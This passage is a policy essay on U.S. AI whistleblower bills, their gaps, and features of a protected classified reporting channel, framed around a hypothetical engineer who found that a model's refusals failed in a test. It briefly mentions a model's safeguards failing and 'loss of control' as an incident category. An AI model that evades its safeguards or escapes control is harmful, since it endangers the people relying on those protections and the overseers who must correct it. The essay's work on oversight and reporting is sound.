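The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would close the biggest gap by covering current and former employees and contractors of private companies. A worker who won her case could get her job back with double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. But the bill protects only lawful disclosures, including those to any member of Congress, and it doesn't make it lawful to give that member classified information. It also restricts only employers, so a government agency could still revoke her security clearance.

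Her company would probably dispute whether the bill covered her report. The bill defines an "AI security vulnerability" as a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire the technology, which doesn't include a failure of a model's refusals. So she would instead have to show a violation of federal law or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, call that phrase unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and warn that it gives employers a built-in defense. For example, if the developer had added some extra monitoring after the test, it could say it had responded appropriately. They want Congress to delete the phrase.

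Gitau and colleagues also point out that the bill wouldn't clearly protect outside evaluators who test a developer's model under a partnership. An evaluator who discovered that the company had reported only its good results would have no employment relationship with it. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone with access to a nonpublic AI system under a written agreement, which would also suit testers with clearances.

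Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's sponsor, tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in November, according to Legal 500. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the House version has not had a markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. The American Leadership in AI Act, a package of more than 20 proposals that includes support for AI whistleblowers, has not had one either.

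The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let developers and members of the public confidentially report critical safety incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. The official would have to review the developers' reports but not the public's. The engineer's problem might not count as an incident, because the bill's list includes stolen models, loss of control and actual harm, but not a safeguard that failed in a test.

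The bill could also affect SB 53. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office names the California law as a target of the bill's ban on new state obligations for developers. The ban concerns audits, incident reports and disclosures by developers, so California's protection for employees might survive. But an employee couldn't usefully report a breach of SB 53's disclosure rules if those rules no longer applied. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is reworking the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws.

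Anthropic has shared a draft of its own AI safety bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the draft would require developers to protect whistleblowers, but doesn't explain how. All bills already before Congress will lapse when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, unless they pass first. The subject will probably return. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that AI whistleblower protections are on the agenda of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator and has won a seat in the House.

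### What a working channel would need

A protected reporting channel lets an employee lawfully report wrongdoing or danger without punishment, even when the report includes classified facts. One that worked for the engineer would need most of the features below, each of which carries a security risk.

1. **A cleared recipient outside the agency that ran the test.** The objection is that every additional person who knows a secret could leak it. But the channel needs only a few people, such as an inspector general's AI staff and the intelligence committees, who already handle secrets at least as dangerous as this one.
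2. **Coverage for everyone with lawful access.** This would include private employees, contractors and outside evaluators. Some of them will see only part of the record and raise false alarms. A false alarm inside a secure channel costs officials some time, whereas one in a newspaper could expose the flaw.
3. **A right to report danger as well as illegality, whether or not it involves an intelligence activity.** Officials may worry about hundreds of complaints from people who simply dislike a policy. "Substantial and specific danger" would exclude most of them, and Gitau and colleagues note that judges have interpreted the phrase for three decades.
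4. **Automatic forwarding.** An agency head could add comments but couldn't stop a complaint from reaching Congress. The agency may know about an operation that wider knowledge would endanger. It could then ask the committees to limit the complaint to their leaders, without deciding for itself that they shouldn't see it.
5. **A faster track before a release.** The engineer has ten days, and the current procedure can take 21. Reviewers in a hurry may misjudge a technical claim. They need only decide within 72 hours whether to alert the committees and the relevant regulator, and can finish the investigation afterwards.
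6. **Protection for both her job and her clearance, with a judge to enforce it.** An employee who had mishandled secrets might file a complaint to avoid punishment, and courts are reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions. The law could let an agency remove her access if it proved an independent security reason. Where it couldn't, a judge could award her damages without ordering the agency to restore the clearance.
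7. **An unclassified warning to the people at risk.** It might point attackers to the flaw, so an official would have to keep it general while still telling hospitals enough to protect their pumps.

These features wouldn't help if everyone in the channel ignored her. Gitau and colleagues want the law to protect public disclosure when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This is reasonable for a company's unclassified records, but for a classified exploit it would let one employee, who might be wrong, make an irreversible decision for every hospital that uses the software.

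Congress could allow a narrower disclosure. If the deadline passed without an answer, the engineer could state publicly that she had reported a serious hazard, when she reported it, and which office had failed to respond. She wouldn't be allowed to name the model or describe the flaw. Attackers would learn very little, though they might guess which company she worked for. Reporters and members of Congress would at least know whom to ask.
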